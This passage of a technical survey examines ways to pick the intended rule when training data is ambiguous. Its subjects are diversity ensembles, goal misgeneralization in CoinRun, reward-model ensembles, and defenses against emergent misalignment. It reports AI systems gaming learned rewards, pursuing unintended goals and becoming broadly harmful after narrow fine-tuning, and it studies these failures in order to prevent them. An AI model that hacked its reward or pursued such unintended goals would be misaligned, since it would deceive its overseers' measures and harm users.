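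Teney and colleagues later trained many models together while pushing their input gradients to be perpendicular. When Lee and colleagues tried this with two models on the fully correlated bird pictures, worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, no better than that of an ordinary pair. Pagliardini and colleagues also got poor results, and suggest this is because two networks that encode the same information can still have perpendicular gradients in many ways.

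### DivDis

DivDis compares the models' answers on target data instead of their gradients. It trains one network with a shared body, or backbone, and several small output layers, called heads. Each head represents one hypothesis. The loss is

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁·Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂·Σ_i D( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) )

L(f_i) is the ordinary training loss of head i on the labelled data, so every head has to fit those labels. I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on unlabelled target data, which is zero if their predictions are independent. The optional last term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions on the target data close to an expected mix p(y), so that no head gives every input the same label. After training, someone labels a few target inputs, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

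Heads rewarded for disagreeing can still use exactly the same features, because one head can disagree completely with another by giving the opposite answer on every target input. The table compares the two measures for rules based on shape and background, with all four combinations of animal and background equally common in the target data.

| Pair of rules | Share of inputs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
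|---|---|---|
| Background, and its exact opposite | 100% | 1 bit |
| Background, shape | 50% | 0 |
| AND, OR | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| Background, AND | 25% | 0.31 bits |

Disagreement is highest for the opposite rule, which is useless, and doesn't distinguish the shape-and-background pair from the AND-and-OR pair. Mutual information is lowest for the shape-and-background pair.

With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on the fully correlated bird pictures. The next table compares DivDis with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for recognising contradictions. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut.

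| Benchmark | Shortcut in training | JTT, worst group | DivDis, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Always works | 26.5% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI | Always works | 40.5% | 71.5% |
| Waterbirds | Usually works | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Usually works | 81.1% | 55.0% |

JTT needs training examples that break the shortcut, and the training data in the first two rows has none. The data in the last two rows does, and the developers tuned both methods there using group labels, which record each picture's combination of label and shortcut. Without those labels, JTT falls to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis scores 81.0% and 55.0%. DivDis is therefore most useful when the training data has no exceptions to the shortcut or nobody has labelled the shortcut. When exceptions and group labels are both available, the CelebA result is a good reason to use another method.

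Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on two medical tasks. One used Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals, some showing tumours. On images from a hospital without labelled training data, DivDis was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. This average accuracy shows better transfer between hospitals, but it doesn't show which features the chosen head uses.

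A more direct test used chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already had a chest drain, which a network can learn to detect instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737, a small gain compared with those on the benchmarks.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a related method at about the same time. D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence, because training them together proved unstable. The first network gets ordinary training. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on each unlabelled picture, which adds the penalty

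A = −log( p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to classes 0 and 1. Suppose the first network gives a cow on sand a 5% probability of being a cow. If the second gives 10%, the penalty is about 2.0, and if it gives 90%, the penalty is about 0.15.

Their theorem covers two binary features that always agree with the label in training. If the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data contain only the combinations missing from training, the best second model uses only the other feature. The table gives test accuracy for one ordinary network and for the better of two D-BAT networks. The unlabelled pictures are like the test pictures in the third column, and come from other classes or another hospital in the last.

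| Task | Ordinary | D-BAT, matching unlabelled data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(For the last column, the coloured-digit task used only the digits 0 to 4, on which the ordinary network scored 27.1%.)

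D-BAT can work without images from the exact conditions in which the model will be used, though it usually performs less well without them. On Camelyon17, D-BAT's 88.8% is the fairer figure to compare with DivDis's 90.4%, because both results used unlabelled images from the same source.

A large network that can distinguish unlabelled pictures from training pictures can also satisfy the penalty without learning a new rule, by keeping the old rule on the training pictures and reversing it on the others. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore gave the penalty a smaller weight in larger networks. The weights across their experiments ranged from 1 to one millionth.

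### What the target data must contain

Both methods need target inputs on which the shortcut fails, but they work best with different proportions of such inputs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured the share of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut still gives the right answer. At 100%, the intended rule and the shortcut give identical answers, so no penalty on those answers can separate them.

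If the share is zero, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, so the shape and background rules always give opposite answers. That suits D-BAT, but it also gives the two rules maximum mutual information, so DivDis avoids the pair it should find. Benoit and colleagues prove that, when the two rules are a horizontal and a vertical boundary in a plane, a sequential version of DivDis finds the diagonal between them in this case. That diagonal is right 75% of the time on balanced data. Pagliardini and colleagues conclude from the same example that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity.

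That conclusion is too strong, because the result reverses when the share is 50%. Training with mutual information then produces the intended boundary. But D-BAT's penalty also penalizes agreement on cows on grass, where both networks should predict "cow", and this can make the second network contradict the training labels.

On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, accuracy dropped by up to 30 points as the share moved away from each method's best value. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour and gender perfectly correlated in training:

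| Share of target pictures on which the shortcut works | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

A developer can't determine this share from unlabelled pictures, because it depends on the missing labels. Methods that learn from labelled data gathered in several environments have a similar limit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that the right features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the spurious feature relates to the label in the same way in every environment. A few environments that differ a lot can be more informative than many similar ones.

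### Whether the intended rule is among the heads

A label can only select a head that is already in the ensemble, but the number of candidate rules grows extremely fast with the number of features that always agree in training. For k binary features, there are 2^(2^k − 2) candidates, which gives the earlier count of 64 when k = 3. The last column below gives the largest number of heads that can all be independent of one another, if all combinations of feature values are equally common in the target data and each head classifies half of them as cows.

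| Features that agree in training | Rules that fit | Most independent heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 8 |
| 5 | about 1.07 billion | 16 |

When shape and background are the only features, the only independent pair of such rules is the shape rule and the background rule, which is what the developer wants. Adding the invisible texture removes this guarantee, because there are then 90 fully independent pairs and only 9 contain the shape rule. With four heads, there are 30 fully independent sets, and 6 contain the shape rule. The diversity loss is the same for all of these sets, so which one the network learns depends on which rules it learns easily.

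Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For some numbers n of target inputs, including every power of two, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is right on more than half. In the cow-and-camel example, the target inputs are a cow on sand and a camel on grass, so n is 2, and the hypotheses background, AND and OR form such a set. They are as diverse as the method requires, but background is wrong on both inputs, and AND and OR are each wrong on one.

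Networks favour simple rules, so results in practice need not be this bad, but they depend heavily on the network. On Waterbirds, the best DivDis head had a worst-group accuracy of 81.3% with ImageNet pretraining and 28.9% without it. Benoit and colleagues also tried both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on the fully correlated version of the dataset. Only 4 of the 20 results exceeded the 50% expected from guessing. DivDis scored highest, at 70.5%, with the pretrained network its inventors used. The original result of 82.4% came from a different build of the dataset and from training with random alterations to the pictures, which Benoit and colleagues turned off.

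The network that works best for one set of target data can be the worst for another. Benoit and colleagues built a training set in which the intended rule agreed with two others, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a convolutional network tends to learn. When the target data always broke the fully connected network's rule, D-BAT reached 89.2% with that network and 56.7% with the convolutional one. When the target data always broke the convolutional network's rule, D-BAT reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the convolutional one.

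Adding heads helped little in these tests. With the second-best network, DivDis scored between 48% and 52% on the bird pictures as the number of heads rose from two to five. With 64 heads on the best network, accuracy fell, perhaps because the loss averages over so many pairs of heads that training no longer separates them well.

More heads help when the data contain more separate features. Lee and colleagues used pictures made of four small images, each of which predicted the label on its own. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number images from 66.5% to 75.1%. Accuracy on the hardest images, from CIFAR-10, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, while a network trained specifically on that feature reached 68.7%. If the hardest feature had been the intended one, even a developer with perfect labels would have ended up with a head whose accuracy was close to chance.

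### Choosing a head

DivDis asks for labels on the target inputs where its heads disagree most. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* notes that this resembles query-by-committee, a 1992 method that shrinks the set of hypotheses consistent with the labelled data by asking for labels where those hypotheses disagree. A single model's uncertainty is a poor substitute because, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains, a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be confidently wrong on examples where that correlation fails, so it doesn't flag them for labelling.

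The heads can also disagree too much. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), when the spurious correlation was perfect, the three members of an ensemble trained to disagree did so completely and with full confidence on almost every test picture. Disagreement then can no longer be used to choose the pictures most worth labelling.

Choosing inputs at random requires more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that the number sufficient to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ is

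m = 2·( ln 2N − ln δ ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and 95% confidence, this is about 35 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points and about 880 if it is ten. By querying disagreements, DivDis found the better head for the digit-and-vehicle pictures with one label.

A single label can also easily be wrong. Suppose two heads always give opposite answers on the queried pictures, and the person labelling them has an independent 10% chance of mislabelling each one. Choosing a head from one label gives the wrong head 10% of the time, while using the majority of five labels does so less than 1% of the time. More labels do not correct a shared bias, though. If the animals are far away and people guess "camel" whenever they see sand, their answers will favour the background head.

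DivDis can keep a useful rule that a restriction to human-endorsed features would exclude, because the labels used to choose a head do not have to come from someone who can recognise the feature it uses. For example, a biopsy can show which of two heads is right about a scan even if the better head uses a pattern that no doctor can see.

Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a head by its heatmap. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, one head's heatmap highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle, so a single training picture was enough to choose between them without target labels. But this works only if people recognise the right feature and the heatmap accurately shows what the head uses, so it brings back the problems of human annotation.

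### Ensembles on large pretrained models

Newer methods add many hypotheses to an existing model at little cost. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attach up to 100 heads to a pretrained language model, mainly to predict which answers different users prefer. Their method, HyRe, has no diversity loss. It adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head, which keeps the heads somewhat different during training. A few labelled examples then set the weight of head k in the final average:

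w_k ∝ exp(−L_k)

where L_k is the head's total loss on those examples. If L_k counts mistakes, a head that gets all five examples right has about 20 times the weight of one that gets three wrong. Counting mistakes also limits the damage from a wrong label, which can cost a head at most a factor of 2.7. With the usual logarithmic loss, a single wrong label could almost eliminate a good head that was confident in the true answer.

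The heads limit what reweighting can achieve. In a test on preferences for harmless answers, averaging the heads equally gave 50.9% accuracy. HyRe raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model on such preferences gave 73.3%. HyRe worked when preferences differed but not when the inputs changed substantially.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, study pretrained image classifiers that adapt to blurred or otherwise damaged pictures without labels. These classifiers are usually adapted by making their predictions more confident. Five runs of one such method had nearly the same average confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The researchers instead keep several adapted copies of the model's normalisation layers, train them to have different input gradients, and average their predictions. This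 improved accuracy by about one to four points over existing methods.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble is reasonable when its members make different accidental errors, but it does not resolve a disagreement about what the label means. If one member classifies by shape and another by background, their average for a cow on sand is undecided, and someone still has to choose between the two members.

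### What several hypotheses cost

DivDis needs about twice the time and memory of ordinary training per step because it processes a batch of target data alongside each labelled batch. Extra heads add little because they share the backbone. HyRe's 100 heads increase the size of a two-billion-parameter model by 0.03%. D-BAT needs more resources because each new member is a complete network. After the choice, a developer can discard the unused members, so the chosen model takes no more time or memory to run than an ordinary one.

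The chosen model may still be less accurate than an ordinary network. Benoit and colleagues also tested DivDis and D-BAT on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in several visual styles and has no deliberately added shortcut. Across ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, the best DivDis head was less accurate than the ordinary network in seven, while the second D-BAT network was more accurate in eight. In the most accurate combination, DivDis scored 70.7%, the ordinary network 75.9% and D-BAT 79.2%. D-BAT also keeps the ordinary network as its first member, so a developer who chooses correctly never does worse than with ordinary training. DivDis has no such fallback, because its diversity loss changes the backbone that all its heads share.

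## Tests on agents and learned rewards

Almost all the evidence so far comes from classifiers. The unintended rule an agent learns can be a goal, and people may understand that goal perfectly well.

### Running past the coin

The earlier example of an agent that headed for a coin's usual place comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran to the right end, avoiding obstacles competently but generally ignoring the coin.

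People can easily understand the goal "go right", so a filter that removes only features people cannot recognise would leave it in place. People would reject it as the agent's goal, but a developer can't just mask the right-hand side of the screen, because the agent has to go there to get the coin in training.

In another experiment, human endorsement also fails to identify the intended feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape are both reasonable ways to recognise the target, and nothing in training indicated which one was intended.

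The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. They then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's apparent goal would have stopped at the wall, but this one ran through it in all 114 cases. Controlling which features enter an agent's estimate of reward therefore does not guarantee control over its behavior.

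Changing the training levels worked better. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large area before the agent stopped relying on location to find it.

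### Two reward functions from unlabelled levels

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea of keeping several hypotheses to this game. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), resembles DivDis in using unlabelled data to separate rules that agree in training. It has four stages:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right, recording which situations earned a reward.
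2. Let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It gets no reward information from these levels.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones to produce two reward functions that both fit the training data. Here, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. Either train on the average of the two, which gives the "prudent" agent, or show a person a high-scoring image for each and train on the one they choose.

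In the last stage, each agent trained for 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own reward function instead of the real one. Armstrong and colleagues then tested each agent on 50,000 levels. The baseline was an agent that ignored the coin and switched randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

| Agent | Reached the coin | Points above baseline |
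|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The average of the two rewards gives half a point for achieving one goal and a full point for achieving both, so the prudent agent tries to get the coin and reach the end. This works because a detour for the coin rarely prevents the agent from reaching the end. If the agent could achieve only one of the goals, either would earn half a point, and the average would give it no reason to prefer one.

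The person's choice provides only one bit of information, but it depends on both candidates being readable. Someone who sees one picture of the character beside the coin and another of the character at the end wall can easily tell which shows the right goal. Readability therefore made the wrong goal easy for a person to reject, though it could not filter that goal out.

These results all come from one game with two obvious candidate goals. In more than half the levels, an agent gets the coin without aiming for it, and the best ACE agent closed only about 36% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The ACE agents trained on levels with randomly placed coins, while the ordinary agent did not. Armstrong and colleagues had no comparison agent that trained on those levels with the "go right" reward, so some of the gain could come from the training levels themselves. The unlabelled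 levels were of the same kind as the test levels, which favours such methods. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the two reward functions.

### Searching for levels where the goals come apart

If a few unusual levels can correct an agent's goal, a training method could look for them automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this using regret, the difference between the best achievable return on a level and what the agent's policy π achieves:

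G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level and V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret instead trains the agent against an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner scores at least 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce this behavior. An adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the same mouse has a regret of up to 1.

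Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this argument. Their guarantee for minimax regret is simple to derive if the agent can see the whole level. The ideal policy then has zero regret on every level, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

Tests of the idea used three small grid-worlds and varied the share of training levels on which the intended and unintended goals require different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents learned the unintended goal unless this share was at least about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest method, which edits levels to make new ones and is given the exact best score for each, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share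 tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Outside such small games, developers rarely know the best achievable score. The practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has reached on a level. This estimate failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent was unlikely to score highly by chance on the unusual levels, which had many keys but few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

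Developers using this method do not need to list forbidden features or know what the unintended goal is. The agent can still use corners and walls to find its way. But developers must be able to train on the unusual levels, and the reward there must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this second assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. An adversary would then also select levels where the reward is wrong, because an agent that does the right thing there appears to have high regret. ACE avoids the need for a correct reward by asking a person to choose among candidates, but the person must be able to tell them apart.

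### Rewards built from taught features

When nobody can write down a correct reward, developers can learn one from people. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let people teach a robot arm the features its reward should use. The robot starts with a few hand-built features, such as the height of its hand above the table. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and none of these features can explain the push, the robot asks for "feature traces", in which the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak.

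Along each trace, the feature should only decrease, so every pair of positions serves as a training example. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in one of their experiments, contains 741 such pairs. A small neural network learns the feature φ by fitting

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / ( e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′) )

which is the probability that the feature is stronger in position s than in position s′. The robot then adds φ to its list and uses the original push to set its weight in the reward.

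Bobu and colleagues compared this method with learning a reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task. The rewards built from taught features were closer to the true reward in all three tasks, whatever the amount of data. Movements planned with them also scored better under the true reward. In a simulator, twelve people new to the method taught features less accurately than experts did, but the resulting rewards were still better than those learned from demonstrations that experts gave on the real robot. All twelve had technical backgrounds and were told which feature to teach.

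A taught feature can be ambiguous. The robot's raw input was 27 position values and the orientation of its hand, and the two were so closely correlated in the traces that training on both was difficult. Before people could teach a feature, Bobu and colleagues therefore had to choose its inputs by hand, giving the network either positions or orientation. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to teaching every feature separately before the reward that combines them.

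### Reward models that ignore length and style

For language models, the learned reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A language model trained to score well can then raise its score while its answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

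In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want the reward to stay the same when only an irrelevant property, such as length, changes. They sort answers into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' distributions of rewards. They use groups because a direct test would require a shorter but otherwise identical version of each answer, which is hard to write.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for the property they want. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to long stories and short factual answers, and −1 to short stories and long factual answers. If half the prompts in each length group ask for stories, the two groups have identical distributions of rewards, yet changing the length of any answer reverses its reward. The penalty can also do harm, because a perfectly accurate reward model violates the equal-distribution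 condition if, for example, 70% of long answers are good and only 30% of short ones are. Wang and colleagues also tried a variant that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. They report that their approach reduces bias towards length, flattery and other irrelevant properties.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, which made its scores much less sensitive to length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers meant to teach the model to separate qualities such as factuality from length, formatting and politeness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases after training, which it measures by counting characters, paragraph breaks or exclamation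 marks.

These corrections cover only the biases someone has listed, and they can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure.

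Changing the training data instead of the reward model's features has also worked. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted each training pair according to its measured effect on benchmark performance. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs where the style points towards the wrong answer, with no loss of overall accuracy. The weights also worked for smaller and larger models of the same family. However, accuracy fell on some safety questions, a drop they traced to a small class of training pairs. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs also does not show how well the reward model would perform once a language model trained against it.

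### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models will not all overrate the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data, and in some runs the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong.

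One test used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. With n as high as 12,500, the researchers saw no over-optimisation if they used the lowest of the five reward models' scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them. Averaging the scores failed to prevent it when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced over-optimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

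Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using real human preferences. They compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining (initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were each pretrained from a different random seed. They then used a larger reward model to judge how often summaries selected by best-of-n sampling beat those of the original model.

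| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining thus removed about a third of the losses, but not the errors that all five models shared. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so people's choices gave no apparent reason to reward lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and lost their numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

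The choice of judge helps explain why the two studies differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was a reward model trained on that data. Coste and colleagues' gold model was also a reward model, so it may have missed errors that reward models share.

Recent theory explains why adding members does not solve this. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, training on its average score approaches training on the average reward model of that kind. The result is ideal only if that average has no bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the benefit as an effective number of independent judges. For J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

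J_eff = J / ( 1 + (J − 1)·ρ )

In their tests, four judges were about as accurate together as 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. Averaging the four reduces the typical error by 18%, whereas averaging four independent judges would halve it. At the same correlation, no number of judges would be more accurate than 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the tests used a model to stand in for true quality, and its errors can't be distinguished from errors the judges share.

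Disagreement among judges cannot reveal errors they all share. If every judge overrates lists by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if lists really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such errors requires some outside measure of quality. When they chose among answers to school maths problems, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points.

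Using judges from different companies does not guarantee success either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of four models from different families. The trained model's accuracy on maths problems improved at first, then fell while the judges' average score for it kept rising.

### What changes between classifiers and agents

Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness as ensembles of classifiers, because all their members can learn the same unintended rule. Adding examples where the intended and unintended rules disagree helps here too, as the CoinRun levels with moved coins show. But a classifier's inputs are usually not chosen to mislead it, whereas training a language model against a reward model in effect searches for the reward model's errors. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the bound on how far the chosen answer's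 score can overstate its quality grows with √(log K), where K is the number of candidate answers, so the bound doubles when K rises from 10 to 10,000.

None of these experiments applied masks, gradient penalties or concept bottlenecks to an agent's goal. The agents' tasks were also simple, and their unintended goals were easy to describe once someone had seen them. Minimax regret would not help with the models that Højmark and colleagues studied, which may pursue whatever the grader rewards. When the grader's score is the training reward, a model with that goal has no regret on any task, so the adversary cannot find a high-regret task.

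## Restricting the internal features of language models

Masks and marked words apply to parts of an input, but developers often want to exclude traits from a language model, such as flattery or malice, that no particular part of the text contains. Every word of a harmful answer to a medical question may concern medicine, so someone marking irrelevant words would have nothing to mark. Researchers therefore work on hidden activations, the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and output. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. If people can name what a direction represents, they can decide whether training may use it.

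The usual test is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one field becomes harmful in general. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 5,400 examples of subtly bad legal advice. The model then gave harmful answers to 25% of general questions unrelated to law, up from 0.1% before fine-tuning. This is a case of goal ambiguity, because "give bad legal advice" and "harm people" both fit the training examples. One explanation Kaczér and colleagues cite is that models learn the broader goal because it takes a smaller change to their parameters.

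### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions while the model trains. If u₁, …, u_k are perpendicular directions of length one that represent unwanted concepts, each activation vector h at the chosen layers becomes

h′ = h − Σ_i (h·u_i)·u_i

Later layers then receive nothing along those directions. Gradients pass through the same projection, so training can't strengthen the concepts along those directions. Developers remove the projection after training.

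*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested. The method required training a sparse autoencoder for each model and then interpreting the features it found.

Concept ablation did less well in a broader comparison. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used nine tests in which the training data showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one, the researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming malicious. On average, concept ablation was worse than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. The results varied greatly between tests, and the averages had wide confidence intervals.

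### Supplying the trait so that the model need not learn it

Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite operation in 2025. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training and takes it away afterwards. To find the direction, researchers ask a model the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, keep the cases where it behaves accordingly, and subtract the average activations:

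e = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋), h̃ = h + α·e

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations under the two prompts, and α sets how strongly training adds the direction e.

A simplified example with single numbers shows why adding a trait during training can keep a model from learning it. Let t be the strength of the trait in the training data, α the strength the developer adds during training, and w the strength the model learns. If training minimises (w + α − t)², the best w is t − α. With t = 5 and α = 0, the model learns w = 5. With α = 5, it learns w = 0, so the trait is gone once the developer stops adding it.

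Kaczér and colleagues tested this on four sets of harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, first to general questions and then to questions in the field the model trained on. The second percentage measures whether the model can still learn the task in its training data, even though harmful answers in that field are unwanted.

| Training data | General: ordinary | General: direction added | General: safe examples added | Own field: ordinary | Own field: direction added | Own field: safe examples added |
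|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Adding the direction reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. But in three of the four fields it also stopped the model from fully learning the narrow task, so it did not cleanly separate the two goals. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

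Harmless tasks fared better, as long as the model was imitating examples. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 48.8% with the added direction and 41.6% without it. Reinforcement learning normally raised a smaller model's accuracy on school maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the direction added, accuracy was 66.0% at α = 1 and 38.3% at α = 5. This is probably because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the added direction distorts them.

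The "safe examples" columns describe a method that changes the training data rather than the activations. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. The rival goals lead to different answers on these examples, so the method is disambiguation through data. It reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3%, almost as much as the added direction did, and the model still learned the narrow task in every field. Kaczér and colleagues judge it the best method overall, although it produced more incoherent answers than steering did.

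A prompt can also supply the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still in capitals. The method needs no access to activations, but it works only if the prompt brings out the trait. In the seven-billion-parameter model that Kaczér and colleagues tested, it cut emergent misalignment by only about 42% on average. The trait can also return when later prompts resemble the training instruction.

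Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they first train to produce the unwanted trait. They keep this adapter attached and unchanged while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. The method works even for abilities that no prompt can bring out. In one test, all the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model had not learned. The model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, though the training data contained no unencoded French. The basic version of the method suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. With variants that kept more of the wanted traits, some prompts could still bring the unwanted ones back.

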